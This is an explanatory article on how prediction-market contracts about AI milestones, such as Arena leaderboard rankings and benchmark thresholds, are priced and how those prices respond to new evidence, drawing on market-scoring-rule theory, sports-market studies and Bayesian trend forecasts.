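# How prediction-market prices for technology milestones respond to new evidence

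## What is a technology-milestone contract?

A technology-milestone contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated technical result occurs by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. The result may be a score on a test of artificial intelligence (AI), first place in a public ranking of AI models, or the release of a named product. Prediction markets, which are venues for trading claims on future events, offer these contracts. The Information, a technology news site, describes Kalshi and Polymarket as the two biggest. Both use real money, while the smaller site Manifold uses play money. Most recent technology contracts concern AI.

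Newspapers and researchers commonly read the price of such a contract as a probability. Whether this is justified depends on how the price responds to new evidence, whether it follows the past rate of progress or the latest news, and how early it rises before a milestone is reached. Few studies have examined technology contracts directly, so the evidence combines recorded prices with research on contracts about elections, sport and other subjects.

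### One contract from listing to payout

Every month Polymarket lists contracts about which company will have the best AI model at the end of that month, for example on October 31, 2026. Each company has its own contract, with a Yes side and a No side.

The resolution rule gives "best" a narrow meaning here. This rule is the written text that decides whether a contract pays, including the source that settles it. For this series, the source is the text leaderboard of Arena, a public website. Unlike a benchmark, which scores answers to a fixed set of tasks, this leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models, picks the better one, and only then learns the models' names. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that Arena converts these votes into a score for each model with a statistical method similar to the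 Elo ratings of chess, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

The rule also covers small details. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Polymarket checks the leaderboard for the December edition at noon Eastern Time on December 31, with "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) switched off. If two companies tie on rank, the higher score wins, and if the scores also match, alphabetical order decides. If Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket waits until it is back online.

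*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that by 13 October Google was at 70%, Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after releasing its Muse Wonder models. Google finished first, so each Google Yes contract paid a dollar and every other company's Yes contract paid nothing. Traders made 30 cents before fees on each Google contract they had bought at 70 cents, and lost the full price of any Anthropic contract they had bought at 23 cents.

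On Kalshi, a staff member applies the contract's rule and declares the result, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket instead relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Voters have little to argue about when a contract depends on a leaderboard, but loosely worded contracts have led to long disputes.

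### Why 40 cents means roughly 40%

Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens trades at 40 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 50% chance expects an average payout of 50 cents, for a gain of 10 cents per contract. A trader who puts the chance at 30% can buy the No side for 60 cents. No pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen, which this trader considers 70% likely, so the expected gain is again 10 cents.

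A person who believes the probability is *p* and buys Yes at price *c* expects to gain *p* − *c* per contract, while a buyer of No with the same belief expects to gain *c* − *p*. Buying Yes raises the price and buying No lowers it, until the money on the two sides balances. If they balance at 40 cents, 40% is a fair summary of the odds at which people with opposing views will bet.

A contract's price is only a rough summary of what traders believe about the milestone. Fees take a share of any gain. The price also depends on how much money each trader commits, so it can differ from the average belief. A contract that pays years from now ties up the buyer's money until then, which can bias its price.

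### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). A trade happens when someone accepts a waiting offer. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, and a trader who buys and immediately sells loses that amount. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price far.

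The percentage a prediction market displays can be the midpoint between offers to buy and sell, rather than a price anyone has paid. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is an example, although it concerns a stock-market listing rather than a technical result. The page displayed 65.5% for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so buying both would have cost 105.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. An offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3.

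The displayed price of a contract that nobody has traded can be meaningless. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket, recorded prices for the year-end ranking contracts in late July 2026. Google was at 12 cents on about $1,400 of trading, and OpenAI was at 9 cents on $194. A contract for "Company B", a placeholder that did not represent any company, was at 50 cents with no trading.

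An automated market maker replaces the waiting offers with a formula. A program sells Yes or No to anyone at any time, and it raises the price of whichever side people buy. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule of the economist Robin Hanson. If traders hold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, the price of Yes is

e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

where *b* is a constant that the operator chooses. With *b* = 100, a trader needs about 41 contracts, at a total cost of some $22, to move the price from 50 to 60 cents. With *b* = 1,000 the same move costs ten times as much. Manifold uses an automated market maker, though with a different formula. The advantage is that a small market always has a price at which people can trade; the drawback is that somebody must fund the program's possible losses.

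### Markets and forecasting polls

Metaculus is a forecasting poll, although writers often quote its figures as market prices. Its users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into one forecast. Nobody buys or sells anything, so there is no price. Users earn points for accuracy, and a confident user cannot move the forecast further by staking more. Surveys of expert panels also combine forecasts without trading.

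A market price and a panel's forecast can differ widely on the same question. One Kalshi market concerns which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators periodically rewrite the questions so that models cannot succeed by memorizing answers. In late August 2026, the bid for Anthropic was close to 60 cents, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then led with 85.99 points, two more than the best OpenAI model. A panel of eight people, described in the article as experts from different fields, gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI model specialized in coding was the most likely thing to change the ranking before the end of the year.

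Part of the gap may come from the rule that all nine listed contracts pay nothing if the outcome is a company Kalshi does not list, which the panel gave a 9.5% chance. Even so, a journalist who reported the panel's 35% as "the market's view" would have been wrong by about 25 points.

Manifold counts as a prediction market because its users trade with one another at a price, though they risk no real money. The Information reported that Manifold traders thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as a person, was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

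### Threshold, ranking and release contracts

A threshold contract pays if a system reaches a stated score or capability by a set date. For example, one Polymarket contract pays if any model reaches 1,520 points on Arena's text leaderboard by 31 December 2026. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* (2026) recorded a price of 64 cents on 24 July. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed three Google models above that score: Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. If those are the scores with style control off, as the contract requires, the condition has been met.

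A threshold contract can contain more conditions than its title suggests. Orrery's *Will the next model released by OpenAI debut at a score* reproduces the full rule for a contract with a threshold of 1,480 points, which traded at 79 cents in early May 2026. For the contract to pay out, OpenAI had to release a model to the general public by the end of the year, Arena had to publish a score for it within seven days, and the score had to be at least 1,480. The contract would not have paid out for a strong model that Arena listed on the eighth day. Because the price covered all of these conditions together, a reader who took it as a forecast of the model's quality alone would have set the odds too low.

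A ranking contract pays if a stated company or model leads a leaderboard on a given date. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket traders priced Google at 97.25% to lead Arena's text table at the end of the month, with Anthropic at 1.45%. DeFi Rate puts the combined volume on Polymarket and Kalshi at about $1.95 million. The payout depends only on the order of the models, however narrow the lead. Carbon, the leading model, was 11 points ahead of the next. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, an 11-point lead means users would prefer the leader's answer about 52% of the time.

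Polymarket and Kalshi also use similar titles for contracts that cover different things. A Polymarket contract covers any eligible model from a company, while Kalshi's monthly contracts each cover one named model. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but all three of Kalshi's listed contracts settled at No because none of the models they named came first. The prices of Kalshi's Claude contracts do not add up to the chance that Anthropic wins, since Anthropic may release a model that Kalshi has not listed. Kalshi also checks the table two hours before Polymarket does.

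A release contract pays if a company makes a named product available by a date. For example, a Polymarket contract on a new release in Microsoft's MAI line of models by 30 April 2026 stood at 100 cents in early May, after $128,100 of trading, according to Orrery. These contracts need to define "released" carefully. The rule for the OpenAI contract above counts an open beta or a rolling waiting list as a release, but not private access. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports a dispute over a much larger contract, on whether Polymarket itself would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch.

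Other contracts pay on an announcement. The Information found that Kalshi and Polymarket prices implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following calendar year. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or claim to have AGI without having built it, so these prices are weak evidence about the technology itself.

### How small technology markets are

Sport dominates trading on prediction markets. In January 2026, when these markets had grown to billions of dollars a month, Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The monthly contracts on the best AI model are among the busiest in technology. Polymarket's volume on them peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025, which would be less than 2% of a market trading $2 billion a month. By October 2026, volume on these contracts had fallen to $4.2 million.

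| Subject | Venue and period | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit | Polymarket, several months | over $100 million | Astral Codex Ten |
| Launch of Polymarket's American platform | Polymarket, to December 2025 | over $59 million | Bloomberg |
| Best AI model at the end of 2026 | Kalshi, to 14 August 2026 | $8.7 million | Lance! |
| Removal of Iran's Supreme Leader | January 2026 | about $6 million | Astral Codex Ten |
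| Best AI model, October 2026 | Polymarket | $4.2 million | DeFi Rate |
| Number of posts by Elon Musk in one week | Polymarket, January 2026 | $686,000 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Best AI model, October 2026 | Kalshi | $97,000 | DeFi Rate |

These totals are not strictly comparable because Kalshi's monthly figures count each contract at its $1 face value. Buying 100 contracts at 3 cents each adds $100 to the volume, although the buyer paid $3.

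Threshold contracts on Arena scores are smaller still. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows about $95,000 of trading across five contracts since their listing, and $38 in the latest day. Struct's snapshot of the same market, taken when trading totaled $89,000, lists 378 traders. In a market this small, a few people can set the price. The OpenAI contract with the 1,480-point threshold rose 15 cents within a day in May on only $971 of trading, and its spread was 5 cents. A jump like that may reflect real news about the model, or one person trading a few hundred dollars on a guess.

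## How does new evidence get into a price?

New evidence moves a contract's price when people trade on it or change the prices at which they are willing to trade. Suppose a Yes contract costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if any AI model reaches a certain benchmark score by the end of the year. A company then publishes a score just short of the threshold. Some traders see the announcement within minutes, others after a few days. Each has to work out how the company measured the score, whether that measurement counts under the resolution rule, and how much improvement is likely before the deadline.

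A trader who now puts the chance at 60% has a reason to buy Yes until the price reaches 60 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 50% will start buying No before the price gets that far. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that changing the price further means taking on more risk, so everyone eventually leaves the price alone until they learn something new.

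### What it costs to move a price

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule makes these steps easy to calculate. If traders hold *q*₁ Yes contracts and *q*₂ No contracts, the program computes

C = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)),

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price at any moment is the cost of the next tiny fraction of a contract.

Take *b* = 100 and a price of 0.40. Moving the price to 0.60 takes about 81 Yes contracts and costs about $40.50, or 50 cents per contract on average. A trader who believes 60% expects a payout of about $48.65, and so a profit of about $8. Stopping earlier or going further would earn less:

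| Price at which the trader stops | Yes contracts bought | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41 | $18.23 | $6.10 |
| 0.60 | 81 | $40.55 | $8.11 |
| 0.70 | 125 | $69.31 | $5.85 |

The rule therefore gives people a reason to move the price to what they believe. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, explains that the total cost of moving a price doesn't depend on the steps taken to get there. If one trader moves the price from 0.40 to 0.50 and another moves it from 0.50 to 0.60, they pay about $18.20 and $22.30. The total is $40.50, the same as for a single trade from 0.40 to 0.60.

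If 60% is the right probability, whoever runs the market expects to lose the $8.11 that the trader expects to gain, in effect paying that much for the information. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the operator's maximum loss as *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, if all outcomes start at the same price. For a Yes/No contract with *b* = 100, that is about $69.

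With *b* = 1,000, a trader with $40 to spend could move the price only from 0.40 to about 0.42, however important the news. Chen and Pennock consider choosing *b* more a craft than a science. If *b* is too small, a few contracts make the price swing wildly, and if it is too large, the price barely moves despite heavy trading.

### How an order book differs

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the trader buys from other people. Suppose the highest bid is 39 cents, and sellers offer 30 Yes contracts at 41 cents, 50 at 45, 40 at 52 and 60 at 62. The trader, who believes the probability is 60%, buys the first 120 contracts for $55.60. The highest bid is still 39 cents but the lowest ask is now 62, so a website that displays the midpoint shows 50.5%. It will show about 60% only after somebody bids close to that price.

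The displayed price in an order book can also change without a trade. If the sellers read the announcement first, they can cancel their offers at 41 and 45 cents and post new ones at 60, which makes the displayed price jump. Under Hanson's formula, by contrast, the price moves only when someone buys or sells.

Traders in an order book have reason to be wary of each other's offers, especially when few people trade. One trader's gain is another's loss, so someone offered 58 cents for a contract they value at 50 may wonder what the buyer has found out. Chen and Pennock describe the extreme case, in which fully rational traders who care only about expected profit never trade. People still trade in real markets partly because many of them do it for fun or overrate their own judgment. An automated market maker avoids the problem because the operator's money lets traders as a group expect a profit.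 Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules partly as a remedy for markets with few traders.

A well-informed trader may not move the price all the way at once. Chen and Pennock note that a trader who alone holds a piece of information can earn more by buying gradually, before others catch on. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who expects to trade again might even push the price the wrong way first, then profit by correcting other people's mistakes.

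### Whose belief the price reflects

When traders disagree, the price depends on how much each one stakes. Economists often assume that traders maximize the average logarithm of their wealth, a cautious strategy that gamblers call Kelly betting. Under this assumption, a trader who thinks the probability of Yes is *pᵢ*, when the price *p* is lower, spends a fraction (*pᵢ* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth on Yes. For example, a trader who thinks the probability is 70% when the price is 50 cents spends 40% of their wealth.

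If the event happens, this trader's wealth grows by a factor of *pᵢ*/*p*, and the same formula gives the loss of a trader who bet on No. Bets only move money from one trader to another, so total wealth has to stay the same. That is possible at only one price:

*p* = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the traders' wealth. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. If a trader with $900 believes 30% and a trader with $100 believes 80%, the price is 35 cents.

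Each trader's weight in the price changes as contracts pay out. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that wealth then moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would revise the probability that each of them is right, so traders with good records gain influence over later prices. This may take a long time for technology contracts, because few have settled and a trader's wealth may come mostly from bets on sport or politics, or from a salary.

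In *Interpreting prediction market prices as probabilities* (2006), Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz argued for reading prices as average beliefs, and central to their argument is the assumption that traders have logarithmic utility. Charles Manski had shown in *Interpreting the predictions of prediction markets* (2006) that the price can be far from the average belief if traders care only about expected profit and stake a fixed budget. Suppose traders with 60% of the money give an event a 65% chance, and the others give it 5%. The price settles at 60 cents, because of every $100 staked, $60 then buys 100 Yes contracts and $40 buys 100 No contracts. The average belief, weighted by money, is only 41%. An outsider can't tell from the price alone which of these two descriptions fits a market's traders better.

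### Why disagreement can hold a price back

Disagreement among traders also affects how far news moves the price. Suppose two equally rich traders each maximize the logarithm of wealth, and one thinks the contract has a 30% chance of paying while the other thinks 70%. Then a result appears that is three times as likely if the contract will pay as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each trader's odds triple, so the first trader's estimate rises from 30% to about 56% and the second's from 70% to 87.5%.

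If the two traders first trade after the news, the price is the average of their new beliefs, about 72 cents. A single person who started at 50%, the average belief before the news, would have reached 75%. The price falls further short of that when the traders disagree more. If they had started at 10% and 90%, it would be 61 cents.

Economists say a price underreacts when it moves less than the evidence warrants. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2015) proves that this happens when traders start with different beliefs and each can invest only a limited amount of money. The more they disagree, the more the price underreacts. An earlier version, *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009), applies the argument to a prediction market whose traders care only about expected profit.

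To see the effect of limited stakes, imagine many such traders with equal budgets and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The price is 50 cents before any news and about 63 cents, instead of 75, if they trade after the same three-to-one evidence. At a higher price a fixed budget buys fewer Yes contracts and more No contracts, so the two sides balance only if some doubters switch to Yes. The price can't rise above what the least convinced of these converts will pay, and that person started at about 37% and now believes 63%. If initial beliefs had been spread evenly from 40% to 60%, the price would have reached about 72 cents.

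Prices can underreact even without a limit on stakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this happens when traders become less averse to risk as they get richer, as the two logarithmic traders above do. If each trader's risk aversion stayed the same at any level of wealth, the price in the 30% and 70% example would reach the full 75 cents.

It also matters whether the traders already hold contracts. Suppose the two logarithmic traders had $100 each and traded at 50 cents before the news. The optimist spent $40 on 80 Yes contracts, and the doubter spent $40 on 80 No contracts. When the evidence appears, the price goes to 75 cents. At that price the optimist's cash and contracts are worth $120 and the doubter's $80, so the optimist's belief now counts for more:

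(120 × 0.875 + 80 × 0.5625) / 200 = 0.75.

Neither trader wants to buy or sell at the new price, so on an order book the price can move all the way there without a trade. Underreaction of this kind is therefore most plausible when a contract opens after the news, or when the news attracts people who had no position before. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2014 draft, an initial underreaction in a longer-running market leads to further moves in the same direction and then a reversal.

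### Price moves during live basketball games

To measure underreaction, a researcher needs to know when each piece of evidence became public and how much it should have changed the price. Basketball data provide both. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied Kalshi contracts on the winners of 1,438 National Basketball Association games between April 2025 and May 2026. They matched the price in each minute with the official record of scores, fouls and other events.

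They then used a model to estimate each team's chance of winning from the pregame price, the score, the time left and recent scoring. The model didn't use the live price, and it never used a game's result to estimate that game's probabilities. Its forecasts were as accurate as Kalshi's live prices.

Prices moved in the right direction, but by less than the model implied. A three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by 3.7 cents on average within the minute, and taking the lead raised it by 4.5 cents. When the model's estimate of a team's chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, the team's price rose by about 6.4 cents in the same minute, and by only about 5.1 cents in the closing stages of tight games.

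Some of the missing movement came later. When a price had risen 10 cents too little, it rose another 1.5 cents in the next minute and 2.4 cents within a quarter of an hour. Angelini and De Angelis also report a larger catch-up of 4.8 cents after subtracting later changes in the model's estimate. That figure is less convincing because, if the model overestimates a team's chances for a minute and its estimate then falls back, the subtraction makes the price appear to catch up even when it was right all along.

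Errors in the model could also make the price response look too weak. The researchers tried four other models, and the response to a 10-point change stayed between 6.4 and 7.0 cents. Leaving out old quotes and wide spreads also made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that one poor model or a few inactive contracts explain the result, but all the models use much of the same game data and could share errors. Prices probably lagged, but by somewhat less than the headline figure suggests.

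Angelini and De Angelis measured liquidity by combining the spread, recent trading volume and the number of open contracts. Prices underreacted more when liquidity was low. In liquid markets, prices responded more fully to conspicuous events, such as lead changes, than to less visible ones. This difference shrank and eventually disappeared as liquidity fell. Traders presumably noticed lead changes in illiquid markets too, but there was too little trading at good prices to turn that knowledge into a new price.

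Traders could not easily profit from the delay. Trading on every gap would have earned about 0.4 cents per contract at the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, but lost 1.2 cents at the prices on offer. A price can therefore remain wrong by a predictable amount when traders would lose money by correcting it.

Studies of other sports have found different results. Croxson and Reade, cited by Angelini and De Angelis, studied football goals scored just before half-time and found that prices adjusted quickly and fully.

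### Random trades on Manifold

A price should also recover when someone moves it without new evidence. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers chose at random whether to buy Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy No until it fell by 5, or do nothing. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the trades.

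The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the Yes and No groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. The last figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, but it is well above zero.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than 10 traders and any in which moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, which were then worth $2.

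Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the move in a week, while the others reversed 17%. Even the top quarter, which averaged 56 traders, reversed only 37%. Recent activity mattered more. Markets with trading in the previous 24 hours reversed about half of the move, and those without it reversed about a fifth.

On Manifold, prices for questions that also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47% of the move, compared with 23% for the rest. This may be because traders could compare the price with an independent forecast. However, only 9% of the markets were also on Metaculus, and a difference this large could occur by chance about one time in ten.

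Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to suggest two reasons why prices did not recover fully. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop trading before they have reversed the whole move. In a simulation with 11 traders of different beliefs, the price returned only about 40% of the way. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees a contract rise from 50 to 55 cents may assume that the buyer knew something and raise their own estimate. In the extreme case where everyone adopts the current price as their estimate, the price doesn't recover at all.

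Rasooly and Rozzi also found the effect in a second experiment with real money, on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The resulting gap narrowed over the next six days but was still visible on each of them. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and these markets were also more active.

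The results contrast with those of an older racetrack experiment, which Rasooly and Rozzi also discuss. Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Camerer removed his bets from the pool, while the Manifold trades stayed in place. Racetrack bettors could also use many earlier races to judge what the odds should be, but people who trade on a new technology rarely have such a record.

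### How many accounts supply the information?

A price can reflect new evidence even if only a few well-funded traders understand it. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) examined 9.3 million Polymarket trades by 491,000 accounts on geopolitical conflicts. Traders bet on whether an event, such as a military strike, would happen by each of several deadlines. Fan and colleagues split the profit on each trade into the part from betting on whether the event would happen and the part from betting on when.

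A small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from timing. Yet their trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within days once current prices were known, and neither did any other group's. The skilled accounts' trades may already have moved prices by the time anyone could learn from them, or the accounts may have known little in advance about imminent events. Large profits also partly reflect large stakes, so they are an imperfect guide to who supplied the information.

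Manifold's records show who moved each price. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday, with markets on outside events, including technology releases. The market creator's orders accounted for 38% of the price's eventual movement toward the outcome in markets on personal goals, and 9% in markets on outside events. One participant can therefore have a large effect on the price if that person knows or controls the result, as an AI company's staff may before a release.

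Chen and colleagues found that automated traders made between 17% and 20% of purchases on Manifold, excluding those by the market's creator. In principle, a program can react within seconds when a leaderboard changes. It can also spot two contracts with inconsistent prices.

However, the evidence that programs make prices adjust faster is weak. Rasooly and Rozzi say that programs looking for mispriced contracts do a large share of the trading on Manifold, yet most of the effect of the random trades the researchers made was still there a month later. Prices might have recovered more slowly without the programs, but neither study compares otherwise similar markets with and without them. A program that detects sudden jumps can undo the effect of a suspicious trade, but it needs a way to distinguish that trade from one based on real news.

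### Thin technology contracts

The basketball results probably understate how long technology prices take to adjust. Everyone agrees on what a three-point shot adds to the score, but a new benchmark result may come from the company that built the model, use a testing procedure other than the one in the resolution rule, or take days to confirm. Researchers also can't estimate the right price response in the same way, because they don't have records of 1,438 similar AI releases.

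Small potential profits are another obstacle. In the worked example, a trader who correctly judged that the chance had risen from 40% to 60% could expect to earn $8. That is little reward for spending an evening reading a technical report, especially if the money is then tied up until December. Trading costs also allow small pricing errors to persist. The contract on whether an OpenAI model would debut at 1,480 points or more traded at 79 cents with a spread of 5 cents. If 79 cents was the midpoint, traders could buy Yes at 81.5 cents or sell it at 76.5. A trader who put the chance anywhere from 77% to 81% had no reason to trade at either price.

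The Manifold experiment is the closer comparison for contracts of this size. Its markets had few traders, and many concerned AI, but most used play money and an automated market maker. Prices of real-money contracts on an order book may recover faster or slower. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a shift of a given size lasts longer in a large market because undoing it costs more, but they did not test this.

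After an announcement, the price of a thinly traded contract can therefore be wrong because it hasn't moved far enough on real evidence, or because it still reflects an earlier trade that had no evidence behind it. The price history alone is rarely enough to tell which. A sudden jump on little trading, like the one in the OpenAI contract, is easier to believe if a dated announcement came just before it and a similar contract on another platform also moved. Comparing platforms is useful only when the two contracts have similar rules and traders on one platform aren't simply copying the price on the other.

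## How far should a price move on a new result?

To judge whether a price moved too little or too far, we need to know how far the evidence should have moved it. Angelini and De Angelis based that benchmark on the records of many basketball games. For AI releases, it has to come from probability theory and the past rate of progress.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A price of 40 cents corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. When a new result appears,

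odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the contract will pay) / (probability of the result if it won't).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A result that is three times as likely if the contract will pay as if it won't raises the odds from 0.67 to 2, so the price should go from 40 to 67 cents. The same evidence should move a 5-cent contract only to 14 cents and a 90-cent contract only to 96. A small move in a price near 0 or 100 cents therefore doesn't show that traders ignored the news.

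A result that everyone expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents, and the chance that a company releases a better model this spring is 95% if the contract eventually pays out and 80% if it doesn't. A release has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, so it should lift the price only to about 44 cents. If spring passes without a release, the ratio is 0.05/0.20 and the price should fall to about 14 cents.

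The release has an 86% chance overall, so the average of the two possible later prices, weighted by their chances, is 0.86 × 44 + 0.14 × 14, or about 40, which is today's price. This holds whenever prices are correct probabilities. If traders could predict that the price would rise on average, they should already have bought.

Bayes' rule also applies when the only news is that somebody has traded. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic model in which a fraction α of orders come from people who know the outcome and the rest are random. A buy order then has a likelihood ratio of (1 + α)/(1 − α). If one order in twenty comes from an informed trader, a single purchase should move a 40-cent price to 42.4 cents, and a single sale should move it to 37.6. A careful market maker would therefore ask 42.4 cents and bid 37.6, so the risk of trading with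 someone better informed is enough to create a spread of almost 5 cents.

### A forecast from past progress

For a technology contract, the hard part is judging how likely a result was beforehand. A trend forecast estimates that probability from the past rate of progress and how much that rate has varied.

A hypothetical contract pays out if the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 165 by 7 August 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which set a record of 157.9.

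The forecast needs an average rate of progress and a measure of how irregular progress is. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the example uses a round 15. The simplest assumption about irregularity is a random walk with drift, in which each day adds the average gain plus a random amount that doesn't depend on earlier days. The example assumes that the total of these random amounts over a year has a standard deviation, or spread, of 4 points. Over a fraction *t* of a year, the spread is 4√*t*.

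Epoch AI's list of records, which contains twelve steps from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, supports that assumption. The squared differences between each step and the gain the trend predicts for it add up to about 28 over 1.74 years. That is about 16 a year, which has a square root of 4.

If the record is *s*, the probability that it stands at 165 or more on the deadline is

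Φ((*s* + 15*t* − 165) / (4√*t*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. On 5 March, 155 days remained. The trend would take the record to 164.3, with a spread of 2.6 points. Since 165 is slightly above that, the probability is about 0.39.

On 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record to 161.3, with 106 days to go. Extending the trend to the deadline now gave 165.6, with a spread of 2.2, and the probability rose to about 0.62. That moved the odds from 0.64 to 1.62, so the new score had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

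The trend already implied 2.0 points of the 3.4-point gain over those 49 days, so only the other 1.4 points were news. If GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159.9, exactly on the trend, it would still have set a record, but the probability would have fallen to 0.37 because the central forecast would have stayed just short of 165, with less time left for a lucky jump. If no model had beaten 157.9 by 23 April, the probability would have fallen to 0.10.

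### Extending the last jump

A trader who looks only at the latest release sees a gain of 3.4 points in 49 days, or about 25 points a year. Extending that rate takes the record to 168.6 by the deadline and gives a probability of about 0.95. To justify a move from 0.39 to 0.95, the new score would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 31.

Forty-nine days are too few to measure a yearly rate. With a yearly spread of 4 points, chance typically shifts a rate measured over 49 days by about 11 points a year, so a measured rate of 25 is not unusual when the true rate is 15. The trader could instead weight each period by its length. Combining 49 days at a rate of 25 with the previous 539 days at 15 gives just under 16 points a year, which implies a probability of 0.66.

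The latest result deserves more weight when the rate of progress itself may have changed. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose 6 points a year among models without the step-by-step "reasoning" that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the 90% range around that trend, which reached only 139. A trader who kept assuming the old rate would have set prices too low for months. But Epoch AI drew the old and new trend lines afterwards, and a trader at the time had only a few scores from which to recognize the change. GPT-5.5 Pro was a smaller surprise, because its score of 161.7 in Epoch AI's September edition of the index was well inside the range of 157.2 to 164.8 for its release date.

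The price should arguably move less than the random walk implies. In a random walk every surprise is permanent, so a model that beats the trend by 1.4 points raises the forecast for all later dates by 1.4. If scores instead scatter around a straight line, a high score is little help in predicting the next one, and the price should barely have moved on 23 April. The record since 2024 gives some support to this second view. Seven of the twelve steps beat the trend, and five of those seven came just before a step that fell short of it. Twelve steps are a small sample, but they suggest that the 23-cent rise was, if anything, too large.

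### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the justified move depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Yearly spread | 5 March | 23 April, at 15 points a year | 23 April, last jump extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.29 | 0.73 | over 0.99 |
| 4 points | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 8 points | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The new score justifies a price rise of about 44 cents if the spread is 2 points, but only about 11 cents if it is 8 points. Two traders who agree on the trend and read the same announcement can therefore differ by a factor of four on how far the price should move if they assume different spreads.

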